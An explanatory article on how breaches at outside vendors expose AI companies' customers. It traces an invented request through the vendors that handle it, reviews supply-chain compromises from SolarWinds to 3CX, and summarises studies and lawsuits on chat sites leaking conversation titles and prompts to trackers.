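# Third-party vendor and integration breaches affecting AI companies and their customers

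## The outside services an AI product depends on

A third-party breach is a break-in at one organisation that exposes the data or systems of another. AI companies and the businesses that use their products rely on vendors, or outside companies, to host their servers, check logins, count visits, answer support tickets and often run the AI models themselves. An attacker who breaks into a vendor can obtain its customers' data or the means to enter their systems. In 2025 this happened to OpenAI's customers through the analytics company Mixpanel, and to businesses that had connected Drift, a sales-chat tool, to their customer records. In October 2026 it happened to customers of Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies.

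The severity of a vendor breach depends mostly on what the vendor held, which varies considerably between vendors.

### The path of one message

In an invented example, a lettings agency called Tenbury pays for Pellam, an AI assistant that reads leases and drafts letters. A Tenbury employee types a one-sentence request for a reply to a tenant who is two months behind with the rent.

Before the employee can type anything, a login service checks who they are. It holds names, email addresses, sign-in records, and either scrambled passwords or a link to Tenbury's own staff accounts. Large AI companies also buy this service from outside vendors. OpenAI's list of outside data processors, last updated on July 9, 2026, includes Okta (through Auth0) for user authentication. It also includes WorkOS, which business customers can choose to use for identity management.

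The page also loads code from an analytics vendor, a company that records how people use a site. The vendor may know who the users are even if it never receives their conversations. The data that an attacker exported from the analytics vendor Mixpanel included names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and account IDs but no chats, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

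The message then travels to Pellam's servers, often through a reverse proxy, a service that stands in front of a website to speed it up and filter out attacks. Many proxies decrypt the traffic, so the text is readable there. Cursor's *安全* ("Security"), as it stood in April 2026, identifies Cloudflare, the AI code editor's reverse proxy, as a company that sees customers' code.

Before passing on the employee's sentence, Pellam's app server adds the lease, the earlier conversation and its own instructions for the model. A typical request in Cursor likewise includes recently viewed files, the conversation history and relevant snippets of code. Anyone who handles the request after that receives far more than the employee typed.

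The next service is the model router, software that picks which AI model will answer. Some companies write their own and others rent one. A router needs an API key to pass requests on. This is a secret string that identifies a customer to a service and authorises its requests. A rented router therefore has access to the text, at least briefly, and to keys that often cost their owner money when somebody else uses them. Requests also don't always go where the user expects. Cursor may send background and summarising tasks to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google whichever provider the user has selected, though it doesn't use models the customer has blocked.

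The model may run at an inference provider, a company that runs AI models on its own servers and returns their answers. The provider needs the text in readable form while the model works on it. Contracts and settings determine what it keeps afterwards. Cursor has a zero-retention agreement with Fireworks for users in its privacy modes, but Fireworks may temporarily store inputs and outputs from users who agree to share data, in order to improve performance. Providers also do some work outside live conversations. Notion (2026), which makes workspace software, used Fireworks for classification jobs that helped customers understand their own AI usage. The dataset that Fireworks identified as affected by its breach included chat transcripts from that feature.

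Most of these services run on a cloud host, which rents out machines and storage. Pellam keeps its database there, with the accounts, saved conversations, uploaded leases and backups. OpenAI lists six companies for cloud infrastructure, plus Snowflake for data warehousing. Anthropic also uses several cloud providers to process customer data.

Pellam's software also sends records of errors and slow requests to a logging tool. A single error record can contain a whole prompt, but logs are easy to forget because nobody set them up to store conversations. Evidently to prevent this kind of exposure, Cursor's engineers made logging functions do nothing by default in the copies of their services that handle privacy-mode requests. A programmer who wants to log something there has to pick a specially marked version of the function.

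If the drafted letter is wrong and the employee pastes the conversation into a message to Pellam's support desk, the support vendor gets a copy too. OpenAI says its support vendors process only what a customer chooses to share in a case. Customers have less choice about moderation. When OpenAI's models flag content as breaking its rules, the company may share samples with outside reviewers, whose platform keeps them for the length of the review.

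### Who has a contract with whom

Tenbury signed a contract with Pellam and with none of the others. Data-protection contracts have a word for many of the companies further along: a subprocessor is a company that a vendor engages to handle personal data on behalf of the vendor's customers. (OpenAI, in the agreement it uses with its own suppliers, defines the term as a processor that a different processor engages, a processor being someone who handles data on another's instructions.)

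"Fourth party" is a looser term for a vendor's own vendor, with which the customer has no contract, whether or not it receives any personal data. Which company counts as the fourth party depends on whose vendors are being described. Pellam's inference provider is a fourth party to Tenbury but an ordinary vendor to Pellam, whose fourth party is whoever hosts the provider's machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports Fireworks's account that attackers struck a cloud provider hosting its research machines and reached those machines through it on October 24. That cloud provider was a fourth party to Notion, a Fireworks customer, and one step further removed from Notion's own customers.

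Many companies publish their subprocessor lists, which can show outsiders part of the infrastructure behind a product. Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, used one to confirm that Anthropic's search features ran on Brave's search engine. OpenAI's list names 19 outside companies, and each additional company raises the chance that at least one will be breached. A June 2026 copy of Anthropic's list, in StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026), includes Cloudflare, WorkOS and the customer-support company Intercom, all of which OpenAI also uses. A breach at any of the three could affect both AI companies, though the lists give only the purpose of each service and not how much data it holds.

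Subprocessor lists omit suppliers whose code goes into a product but who never process customer data. They can also omit a provider when the customer uses its own account with that provider. The *Subprocessor List* for Zed, another code editor, states that AI providers are not acting as Zed's subprocessors when a customer uses them through its own API key. The customer then has a contract directly with the provider, but the data may still pass through the product vendor's servers. In Cursor, a request made with the user's own OpenAI key goes first to Cursor's servers at Amazon, because Cursor assembles the prompt there.

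### Copies, credentials and code

Almost everything these vendors hold is a copy of data, a credential for another system, or code that runs inside the customer's systems. What a vendor holds determines its reach, meaning everything an attacker can read or change after compromising that vendor alone.

An attacker who steals copies of data usually gets only what those copies contain. If an attacker breaks into Pellam's inference provider and finds a month of stored requests, they can read the lease and the tenant's arrears, and Tenbury can't undo the disclosure. But the attacker hasn't accessed Tenbury's or Pellam's computers, and can read next month's letters only by staying inside the provider. Stolen copies sometimes help an attacker break into other systems or deceive people. People paste passwords into chats, which is why Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they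 had typed into its AI. Even a list of names and addresses helps someone write a convincing fake email.

Stolen credentials can give an attacker access to more than the vendor has stored. If the attacker instead breaks into Pellam's rented model router and takes Pellam's API key, they can send requests to the AI provider at Pellam's expense. Depending on what the key permits, they may also be able to read files that Pellam keeps in its account there. Tenbury may also have connected its mailbox to Pellam so that Pellam can look up old letters. That connection is an integration, a standing link that lets one service read or change data in another, and Pellam holds a token for it. A thief who takes the token can download years of correspondence from the mail provider that Pellam never copied. The companies can at least cancel a stolen key or token, which they can't do with a stolen transcript.

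An attacker can get into an AI product through a vendor's code. Developers often add a vendor's service by building in its software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that becomes part of the app or website and that they usually don't read line by line. If Pellam's page loads a fresh copy of the analytics vendor's SDK at each visit, an attacker who alters that file at the vendor can copy whatever users type from then on, even though the vendor's own database never had the messages. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) similarly warns that any script on the page where a user lands after approving a connection can read the login credentials in that page's address, and says the page should therefore carry no third-party analytics.

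Altered code on a server tends to target environment variables, which are named settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers put API keys in them to keep the keys out of the source code, which many people can usually read. This doesn't protect the keys from a malicious package running inside the program, since all the code in a program can ordinarily read its variables. An attacker who compromises one vendor's code can therefore steal keys for several others.

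### What an OAuth token permits

Several of the largest thefts have depended on tokens like the one for Tenbury's mailbox. The token comes from OAuth, a standard way of letting an application act in somebody's account without having their password.

The older method was to hand the application the password. Hardt lists what was wrong with that. The application had to keep the password, typically in readable form, and it got far broader access than it needed. The user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others as well. And a break-in at any one of those applications exposed the password and everything behind it. Under OAuth the grant goes like this:

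1. The Tenbury employee clicks "connect mailbox". Pellam sends the employee's browser to the mail provider with Pellam's identifier, a return address and the scope it wants. Scope is the set of actions and data that a token permits, here reading mail.
2. The mail provider checks who the employee is, with a password and perhaps a code from a phone, and asks whether to allow the connection. Pellam never receives the password.
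3. If the employee consents, the mail provider sends the browser back to Pellam with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a maximum life of ten minutes.
4. Pellam's server sends the code to the mail provider, together with a secret of its own that proves the request comes from Pellam.
5. The mail provider returns an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token, which lasts longer and whose only use is to obtain new access tokens.

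From then on, Pellam attaches the access token to each request for mail. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard, includes a sample reply in which the access token lasts an hour. When the token expires, Pellam uses the refresh token to get a new access token without the employee noticing.

Jones and Hardt define the bearer token, the ordinary kind, as one that anyone who holds it can use in any way that any other holder can. The mail server checks that the token is valid, is current and covers the request, but it doesn't check who is sending it.

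A stolen token gets around passwords and multi-factor login because the employee already proved their identity in step 2, and the token keeps working after that check. A thief who takes it from Pellam's servers can use it without being asked for a password or code. Changing the password may not stop the thief. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) allows services such as mail providers to cancel refresh tokens when a user changes their password, but doesn't require it.

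Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that refresh tokens attract thieves most, because they carry the full access the user granted and can be used to get new access tokens. When the application runs on a server and can keep a secret, a refresh token works only for that application, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it without the secret from step 4. This protects against a token that leaks by accident, but much less against someone who has broken into the vendor, where the token and the secret may be on the same machine. Lodderstedt and colleagues also recommend tying access tokens to a cryptographic key, so that having the token is not enough to use it, though they note that this fails if the attacker gets both the token and the key.

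### Whose systems the attacker entered

After the Mixpanel incident, OpenAI wrote, "This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems." Notion used nearly the same words about Fireworks. Both statements can be true even though customer data was exposed, because the attackers entered a vendor's computers. The data was there because the AI company had sent it, or let the vendor collect it, in the ordinary course of business. Whose computers were breached probably matters little to someone whose conversation is in the stolen file.

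It's still useful to distinguish a vendor breach from a breach of the AI company itself. A breach of the company could expose anything it holds, while an investigation of a vendor breach can start from the narrower list of data the vendor had. The records of a vendor breach are also on the vendor's machines, so OpenAI relied on Mixpanel, and Notion on Fireworks, to hand over the affected data before either could work out which customers to warn.

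The phrase is less clear when it is applied to credentials. A thief with Pellam's token can read Tenbury's mail even though the mail provider's software works as designed and Tenbury's passwords are all still secret.

Compromises of outside code are the hardest to assess, because the attacker's instructions may run on the company's own machines, and the effect then depends on what they did there. OECD's April 2026 incident entry, *OpenAI Issues Urgent Security Update for Mac Apps After Supply Chain Attack* (2026), describes a compromise of Axios, an outside development tool that OpenAI used. The entry records no breach of user data or systems, but OpenAI urged people to update its Mac apps to guard against counterfeits.

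## Supply-chain compromises before generative AI

Attackers used all of these routes against ordinary software vendors before many companies had AI products. Security specialists call such break-ins supply-chain attacks. Strictly, the term refers to attacks that alter a vendor's software before customers receive it, but many people use it for any attack that reaches an organisation through a supplier. Six cases from 2020 to 2023 cover most of the methods that recur in the AI incidents.

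### SolarWinds and its two victim counts

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, which organisations use to monitor and manage the devices on their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had broken into the company by about January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. SolarWinds never established how the intruders got in.

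SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains that the attackers planted a program in the build environment for Orion, the automated system that turns source code into a finished product. The program inserted a backdoor called SUNBURST during the build, leaving the source code unchanged. The attackers rehearsed in October 2019, and SolarWinds unknowingly shipped the backdoor in versions released between March and June 2020. Reviewing the source code would not have revealed the backdoor. Checking the digital signature would not have helped either, because a signature proves which company issued a file, and companies sign the finished build, including anything an intruder has already added.

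The backdoor lay dormant on a customer's machine for about two weeks, then collected information about the system and tried to contact the attackers' server. The attackers used the information it sent back to decide which customers were worth pursuing.

Most customers of SolarWinds, whose Orion software was distributed with a backdoor, were not hacked. *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted* (Paganini, 2020) quotes a December 2020 filing in which SolarWinds said it had written to about 33,000 Orion customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 had installed an affected version. Some news reports then gave 18,000 as the number of organisations hacked. About five months later, SolarWinds said the figure was a count of downloads and estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers. Some customers had never installed the update, and others had installed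 it on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact anyone. For the rest, SolarWinds relied on a sample of DNS data, which shows when computers look up a server by name, and found that very few had communicated with the attackers.

SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, but the US government's early assessment also suggested one. The *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), from the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA, the agencies handling the response, said that "a much smaller number" than 18,000 had suffered further intrusion. GAO later counted nine federal agencies among them.

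The larger figure still matters because each of those customers had to investigate whether the attackers had used the backdoor. The government told federal agencies to disconnect or switch off affected copies of Orion without waiting to find out.

### Secrets stolen from developers' tools

Codecov sells tools that measure how much of a program's code its tests cover. Its customers ran a short script, the Bash Uploader, on their continuous integration (CI) systems, the servers that build and test code each time a developer changes it. Many fetched a fresh copy of the script from Codecov for each run. CI systems are attractive targets because they need credentials for many other services and usually keep them in environment variables.

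Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) traces the attack to a public Docker image, a packaged copy of Codecov's software. One layer of the image contained a key to the online storage where Codecov kept its Bash Uploader script. The attacker extracted the key and added one line to the script, which sent every environment variable and the address of the customer's code repository to an outside server. According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), the attacker altered the script periodically from January 31 to April 1, 2021, leaving 108 separate windows in which it was malicious. A customer was exposed if one of its builds fetched the script during any of these windows.

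Codecov did not give the number of victims in either of its two accounts. Investigators told Reuters that the attackers had gained restricted access to hundreds of customers' networks (*Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites*, 2021). One victim, the security company Rapid7, disclosed that the attackers had reached some of its source code, according to Security Magazine's *Rapid7 victim of a software supply chain breach*.

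A year later an attacker obtained OAuth tokens issued to two more developer services, Heroku, which hosts customers' apps, and Travis CI, which builds and tests code. Customers had connected both services to the GitHub accounts where they stored their source code. According to GitHub's *Security alert* (2022), the attacker first used the tokens to list the organisations that the user belonged to, for most of the affected accounts. The attacker then chose targets from the lists, looked up the private repositories of accounts of interest, and copied some, taking code from dozens of organisations. GitHub concluded that the tokens hadn't come from its own systems, because it doesn't store them in usable form, but the alert doesn't explain how the attacker got them from Heroku and Travis CI.

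GitHub's npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, was among the victims. GitHub believes that the attacker used a token for reading code to find an Amazon cloud key in npm's private code, then used that key to enter the systems that run the registry. On April 15, 2022, GitHub assessed that the attacker had not changed any packages. Changed packages could have spread malicious code to the many programs that depend on npm. Identifying the affected users took much longer than closing the security gap. GitHub detected the intrusion on April 12 and finished notifying affected npm users on June 2, according to its *npm security update* (2022).

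In December 2022, a thief stole customers' secrets directly from CircleCI, another CI service. Malware infected an engineer's laptop on December 16, and the company's antivirus software missed it. According to CircleCI (2023), the malware stole the cookie for a session in which the engineer had already passed two-factor login. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for CircleCI's live systems, so the thief could reach those systems. On December 22, the thief copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted this data in storage, but its software needed to decrypt the data to use it, and the thief took the encryption keys from a running process.

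On January 4, 2023, CircleCI told all its customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. The company replaced their GitHub tokens for them, which took a week, partly because GitHub limits how quickly a service can make requests. By the time CircleCI published its account, fewer than five customers had reported misuse of stolen credentials. This number is much weaker evidence than SolarWinds's estimate of fewer than 100, which came from records of contact with the attackers' server, because CircleCI said it had no way of knowing whether stolen secrets had been used on other companies' systems, such as Amazon's.

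### Session tokens in Okta's support files

When a customer of the login vendor Okta has a problem, it can send Okta's support staff a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between a browser and a website. The recording may include a session token, which the browser sends to show that the user has already logged in. Like a bearer token, it can be used by anyone who has it, until the session ends.

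From September 28 to October 17, 2023, an intruder had access to files from 134 customers in Okta's support system and used session tokens to take over accounts at five of them. Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), gave these figures in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*. The intruder had the password to a service account, which is meant for software rather than a person. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the password had been saved to that Google account. Bradbury thought the password was most likely exposed when someone compromised the Google account or one of the employee's personal devices.

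Several weeks later Okta discovered that the intruder had taken more. Bradbury (2023), in *October Customer Support Security Incident*, disclosed that on the first day they had downloaded a report listing every user of the support system. Investigators had earlier recreated the report with its standard filters on and got a much smaller file. When they compared file sizes, they realised that the intruder had turned the filters off. Nearly all of Okta's customers were on the list, although for 99.6% of the users it gave no contact details beyond a name and an email address. (Auth0, the Okta product on OpenAI's current vendor list, had a separate support system that the intruder didn't enter.)

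Okta's breach therefore has three victim counts. Almost every customer lost contact details, 134 had files exposed, and five had sessions hijacked.

### 3CX and the attack behind the attack

3CX makes software for business phone calls. In 2022 one of its employees installed X_TRADER, a futures trading program, on a personal computer. The installer contained malware, even though it came from the website of the program's maker, Trading Technologies, and had a valid digital signature. Trading Technologies had reportedly retired the program in 2020 but still offered it for download.

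3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* gives the security firm Mandiant's account of what followed. Two days after infecting the employee's personal computer, the attackers, whom Mandiant linked to North Korea, used work credentials stolen from it to log in to 3CX's network. They collected more credentials as they moved through the network, until they controlled the systems that built the Windows and Mac versions of 3CX's app. 3CX then sent its customers a malicious version of the app. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that Mandiant had never before seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another.

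3CX had more than 600,000 customers, according to the *3CX Supply Chain Attack* entry (2025) in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, but the attack affected only some of their systems. The altered app could install a program that collected system details and browser history. The attackers used their full backdoor on only a few targets and were particularly interested in cryptocurrency companies. The security company Kaspersky found that backdoor on fewer than ten machines, according to its Securelist report *Not just an infostealer* (2023). Kaspersky could count only the computers that sent it data, so the total may have been higher. The attackers also reached other companies through X_TRADER. Symantec's *X_Trader Supply Chain Attack Affects Critical Infrastructure Organizations in U.S. and Europe* identified four, two in energy and two in financial trading.

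Trading Technologies objected to the term "supply-chain attack". It told Zero Day, in *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*, that it had never supplied 3CX with anything. This is a fair objection to the term, but it makes the case more worrying, because 3CX could have checked all its vendors and never come across Trading Technologies.

### Who noticed first

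In all six cases somebody other than the breached vendor raised the first alarm.

| Breached vendor | Earliest known intrusion | First warning | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | January 2019 | November 2020 | A security firm |
| Codecov | January 31, 2021 | April 1, 2021 | A customer |
| Heroku and Travis CI | April 9, 2022 | April 12, 2022 | GitHub |
| CircleCI | December 16, 2022 | December 29, 2022 | A customer |
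| Okta | September 28, 2023 | September 29, 2023 | A customer |
| 3CX | Late 2022 | March 2023 | Security companies |

(The April 9 date is when someone downloaded Heroku's own private code, according to a Heroku statement in The Stack's *GitHub hacked npm data downloaded in an evolving supply chain attack*. The theft of the tokens must have come earlier.)

A Codecov customer noticed the attack when the checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, for the script they had downloaded didn't match the one on GitHub. Any customer could have made the same comparison during the two-month attack, but Codecov admitted that it had never properly documented how.

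Okta was slow to trace the intrusion despite early warnings. The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta one day after the intrusion began, but Okta first suspected that malware or phishing had compromised 1Password itself. BeyondTrust, another security company, made a similar report on October 2. Bradbury explains that Okta's investigators searched the wrong records for two weeks. They looked for the log entries created when someone opens a file from within a support case, but the intruder had gone directly to the list of files, which creates a different type of entry. Okta found the right entries only after BeyondTrust supplied an IP address that the intruder had used.

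### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI services rely on the same arrangements. Pellam, the invented assistant from the previous section, holds a token for its customer's mailbox, as Travis CI held tokens for private code. Its model router stores API keys, as CircleCI did. If an attacker breaks into one of Pellam's vendors, Pellam may not find out until someone else notices.

There is a good case that AI adds little that is new to these attacks. The 2025 theft of Drift's tokens used the same method as the Heroku and Travis CI thefts. The malicious releases of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many AI models, resemble Codecov's altered script. The agent traces stolen in the 2026 Fireworks breach, which record what an AI agent did at each step, have a precedent in the HAR files stolen from Okta. The standard advice also predates these breaches. In 2022 GitHub told customers to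 remove connected applications they no longer needed, and in 2023 CircleCI recommended that they use short-lived credentials wherever possible instead of storing permanent ones. A company that had followed both recommendations would have had less to lose when its AI vendors were attacked.

AI changes what a thief can gain from these old methods. Developers put secrets into CI systems on purpose, and Codecov could tell its customers to list theirs with a single command. But few companies could list every password their employees have typed into a chat, so leaked conversation logs make it much harder to work out what to replace. A thief with a stolen AI key can also sell the use of the models without breaking into anything else. An assistant meant to handle whatever its users ask may need permission to read mail, search files and change records, and a thief who steals its tokens gains those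 permissions.

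## Trackers and analytics code in AI chat products

An analytics vendor can receive parts of people's conversations without a break-in, even if nobody at the AI company meant to share them. The company's own website sends the data through vendors' code, which its developers added to count visits, find faults or measure advertising. Researchers call this kind of code a tracker, whatever its purpose.

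### What a tracker sends

At Pellam, the invented letter-drafting assistant, the analytics vendor's code would work like this:

1. A Tenbury employee opens Pellam. The page tells the browser to fetch the vendor's script, and the browser runs it. The script can read nearly everything on the page, as Pellam's own code can.
2. The script looks for a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser stores, containing a random ID. If it finds none, it creates one, which lets the vendor recognise the browser next time.
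3. The employee does something the script watches for, such as opening a conversation. This is an event.
4. The script reads the page's address and title, and adds any details that Pellam's developers have chosen to attach, known as properties.
5. The browser sends the record straight to the vendor. It doesn't pass through Pellam's servers, so Pellam may have no copy of what it disclosed.

One such record might look like this:

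| Field | Invented value | What the vendor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Event | page_view | Someone opened a conversation |
| Time | December 2, 2026, 10:14:07 | When they opened it |
| Visitor ID | 7f3a90c1 | Which earlier visits came from the same browser |
| Hashed email | b41c07e2 | Whose account it is, if the vendor already knows the address |
| Page address | /chat/58d2e7 | Which conversation they opened |
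| Page title | Letter to tenant two months in arrears | What the conversation is about |
| Plan | Business | What Tenbury pays for |
| Browser | Chrome on Windows | What software they use |

The vendor also sees the employee's IP address, which gives a rough location. Hashing turns an email address into a string that can't be directly reversed. But the same address always produces the same string, so a vendor that has the address from another source can hash it and look for a match.

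Phone apps do much the same through an SDK inside the app. Advertising pixels, such as Meta's and TikTok's, work this way too, but send the record to an advertising company that may be able to match it to the person's account on its own service. Session replay tools collect much more, copying the contents of the page as it changes so that a developer can later watch the visit like a video.

### How conversations get into the data

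Developers designed trackers and analytics code for ordinary websites, where a page title reveals little about the visitor. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop page called "Men's Running Shoes". Chat products often generate a short title for each conversation and show it in the browser tab, so a script that collects page titles by default collects a summary of what the user asked.

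To find out when these leaks happen, Bekos and colleagues tested nine general-purpose chat sites where they had already seen them, using a modified browser that logs what each script reads and sends. Six sites sent the conversation's title or the prompt to an outside company as soon as the user submitted a question. All nine sent the title when the user went back to an older conversation, because the sites treat each conversation as a new page and the trackers record a page view. On Writesonic, deleting a conversation also sent its title to Google Analytics.

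Page addresses can reveal as much as page titles. You.com put the user's whole prompt in the page address, where Google's advertising scripts collected it. On average, each test prompt was sent to Google in 92 requests.

A conversation's web address is sensitive if anyone who has it can open the conversation, even if the address contains only random characters. LeakyLM, a May 2026 report from the Madrid institute IMDEA Networks, found that Grok conversations could be opened this way by default. Grok sent the addresses to Google, and also to Meta and TikTok if the user had accepted optional cookies. When a user deliberately shared a Grok conversation, the shared page included a screenshot and a hidden description containing the exact text of messages. TikTok's pixel collected the description and the screenshot's address.

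Session replay services can capture conversations with a chatbot because they record what appears on the page. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found readable prompts and parts of the replies in data that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent to one such service, Microsoft Clarity. Clarity also received the user's name and email address, apparently just because the sites displayed them.

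Support widgets and maps can leak data too. On Claude and Mistral, Intercom's support widget sent Intercom the user's name and email address when the page loaded, even if the user never opened the widget. To display a Google map, Genspark sent Google the user's full prompt as the search term.

### What researchers measured

The earliest of the main studies, *Big Help or Big Brother* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025), looked at AI assistants that people install in their browsers, which can read the pages a person visits. It was presented at the USENIX Security conference. A UC Davis summary with the same title lists nine assistants, including Monica, Sider, Merlin, Perplexity and Copilot. It reports that such assistants often shared personal information with outside trackers as well as with their makers' servers.

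The IMDEA researchers extended their work to phone apps in September 2026. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez et al., 2026) tested nine AI chat services on the web and the Android apps that eight of them offer.

| Study | Products tested | What went to outside companies |
|---|---|---|
| Jazlan and colleagues | 20 chat sites | Some data from 17, conversation addresses or IDs from 15, readable conversation text from three by session replay |
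| LeakyLM | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity | Conversation addresses from all four |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Nine chat sites and eight Android apps | Conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots from six sites and three apps |
| Bekos and colleagues | 42 chat sites | Titles from 21, exact prompts from nine |

Jazlan and colleagues created new accounts, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each site and recorded the traffic until the reply was complete. They used Chrome because it doesn't block trackers by default. They decoded the traffic and searched it for the prompt, the title, and the account's name and email address, including hashed versions. Three sites contacted no outside company, but two of them belong to Google and Meta, which run their own trackers.

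Bekos and colleagues ran a longer test from the eastern United States between May 6 and May 20, 2026. They accepted all cookies, asked two questions on each site and switched between the two conversations. Of the 42 sites (counting two modes of one product, iAsk, separately), 17 were for education, health or legal questions, where users might expect more privacy, but these leaked about as often as the general ones. One health site sent out a prompt that began by describing anxiety and trouble sleeping. AI Lawyer sent conversation titles to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in the same requests as the user's email address.

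A title is more sensitive when the recipient also knows whose it is. On 15 of the 21 sites that leaked titles, at least one company received both the title and the user's email address, usually hashed. On eight of those sites, the company received both in the same request or with a shared ID that would let it link them. On the other seven, the company would have had to match them some other way, perhaps by IP address.

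Rejecting optional cookies helped only with some trackers. According to LeakyLM, it stopped Claude's data from going to Meta and Grok's from going to TikTok. But Grok sent titles to Google whatever the user chose, and so did ChatGPT for people logged in to free accounts. Jazlan and colleagues also tested private chat modes on the seven sites that offered them and found no names, emails or chat content going to outside companies.

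The results are less consistent than the totals suggest. Jazlan and colleagues saw prompts leaving Genspark and ChatOn in April, while Bekos and colleagues recorded only titles from both in May. The sites may have changed, or the two methods may have detected different things. Each team ran only a few sessions per site, which the academic reviewers of *Penny for Your Prompts* raised as a concern. Neither set of sites was a random sample, so "half of 42" is not an estimate for all chat products, but it is good evidence that the problem is common and affects well-known products.

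### Data sent and data misused

All of these researchers saw data leave a browser or an app, but they couldn't see what the recipients did with it. They didn't know whether Google or Microsoft stored a title, whether an advertising system used it, or whether any employee read it. LeakyLM says the IMDEA researchers did not yet have evidence of trackers reading conversations.

ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, a newsletter post with nearly the same title, argues that the report was more dramatic than its evidence justified. Only for Grok and some Perplexity settings could a leaked address have let a tracker open the conversation, since ChatGPT and Claude addresses work only for the account's owner unless the owner shares them. This is right about addresses. It matters less for titles, because a company that receives "Letter to tenant two months in arrears" has already learned something private without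 opening anything.

Whether a vendor misuses data matters less for breaches, because a thief can take stored data that the vendor never looked at. In May 2026, Bekos and colleagues found that Writesonic was sending both email addresses and chat content to six companies. One was Mixpanel, which had customer data stolen the year before.

### Lawsuits over trackers

Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user in San Diego, sued OpenAI in federal court on May 13, 2026. Her lawyers, in Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), allege that OpenAI let Meta and Google receive the topics of her questions through the title of the browser tab. They say Meta also received cookies containing her Facebook ID, and that Google received a Google account ID and a hashed email address. They argue that this was wiretapping under federal and California law, and the California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation.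 (The complaint is wrong that Google can "decrypt" a hashed address, but Google could match it against addresses it already has.)

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss Couture's amended wiretapping suit, arguing that her lawyers were presenting ordinary analytics and marketing tools as eavesdropping devices, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026). OpenAI also argued that she had consented. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes the company's position that its terms and privacy policy tell users their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". The motion was still pending when MediaPost reported on it on August 21.

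The measurements support part of Couture's account of what was sent. Bekos and colleagues recorded ChatGPT sending conversation titles to Meta and email addresses to Google in the month she sued, and the IMDEA researchers saw titles going to Google. Whether users consented is harder to judge. Jazlan and colleagues read the privacy policies of all 20 products they tested. Every policy mentioned purposes such as analytics or advertising, but eight policies named none of the outside companies the researchers had seen receiving data. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but left out Microsoft Clarity, which was receiving conversation text.

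An earlier suit made broader claims against Perplexity. David Noel, who first sued as John Doe on March 31, 2026, alleged that the company had given Meta and Google complete and partial transcripts of his conversations, even in its Incognito mode. Perplexity told Redwood City Pulse that it had not been served with such a lawsuit and could not verify the claims. Meta pointed to its rules for businesses, according to Shopifreaks' *Perplexity AI Sued for Allegedly Sharing User Conversations With Meta and Google* (2026).

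Noel withdrew the case on May 1, before any of the three companies had answered it in court, as PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) explains. He can file it again. Perplexity had stopped using Meta's pixel on April 3, possibly because of the suit, so the Incognito claim is now hard to check. Jazlan's team found no such leak in Perplexity's private mode, but they published in late April and may have tested it after the pixel was removed.

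### Collecting less

AI companies have good reasons to use analytics. If Pellam's letters stop loading in one browser, an error tracker can alert its engineers before customers complain. Usage counts can show that people abandon a feature halfway through, and experiments can show whether a new version works better. A small company can get all this from a vendor in an afternoon, much faster than it could build it.

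Very little of this needs to identify anyone or reveal what they asked. Pellam could change the page title in the invented record to "Chat", shorten the address to "/chat" and drop the hashed email. The vendor could still count how many people opened a conversation and record when they did so and in which browser. Pellam could no longer look up one customer's history in the vendor's tool, which its support staff might miss. Jazlan and colleagues recommend similar changes. They point out that Character.AI was sending users' email and IP addresses to its error-monitoring vendor, although ordinary error monitoring needs neither. They also advise companies not to use session replay on logged-in chat pages or, if they do, to hide the prompts, replies and account details before the tool records them.

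Pellam could instead self-host its analytics software, running it on its own servers. No analytics vendor would then have a copy of the data that could leak, but Pellam would have to maintain the software and protect the data itself. Sending data to an address on a product's own site isn't proof of self-hosting, because the data may still end up elsewhere. Microsoft Copilot sent its session replay data to an address on its own site, and ChatGPT did the same with records containing fields from two outside analytics services, Datadog and Statsig.

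With server-side filtering, the browser sends events to the company's own server, which removes sensitive fields and passes the rest to vendors. How much this protects users depends on what the company chooses to remove. The settings the IMDEA researchers found in Claude blocked conversation titles and account IDs from going to Facebook but allowed email addresses. For users who had accepted optional cookies, the same settings covered forwarding to 11 advertising and analytics services. Ad blockers can't stop this forwarding because it happens between servers, so the technique can hide data sharing as well as reduce it.

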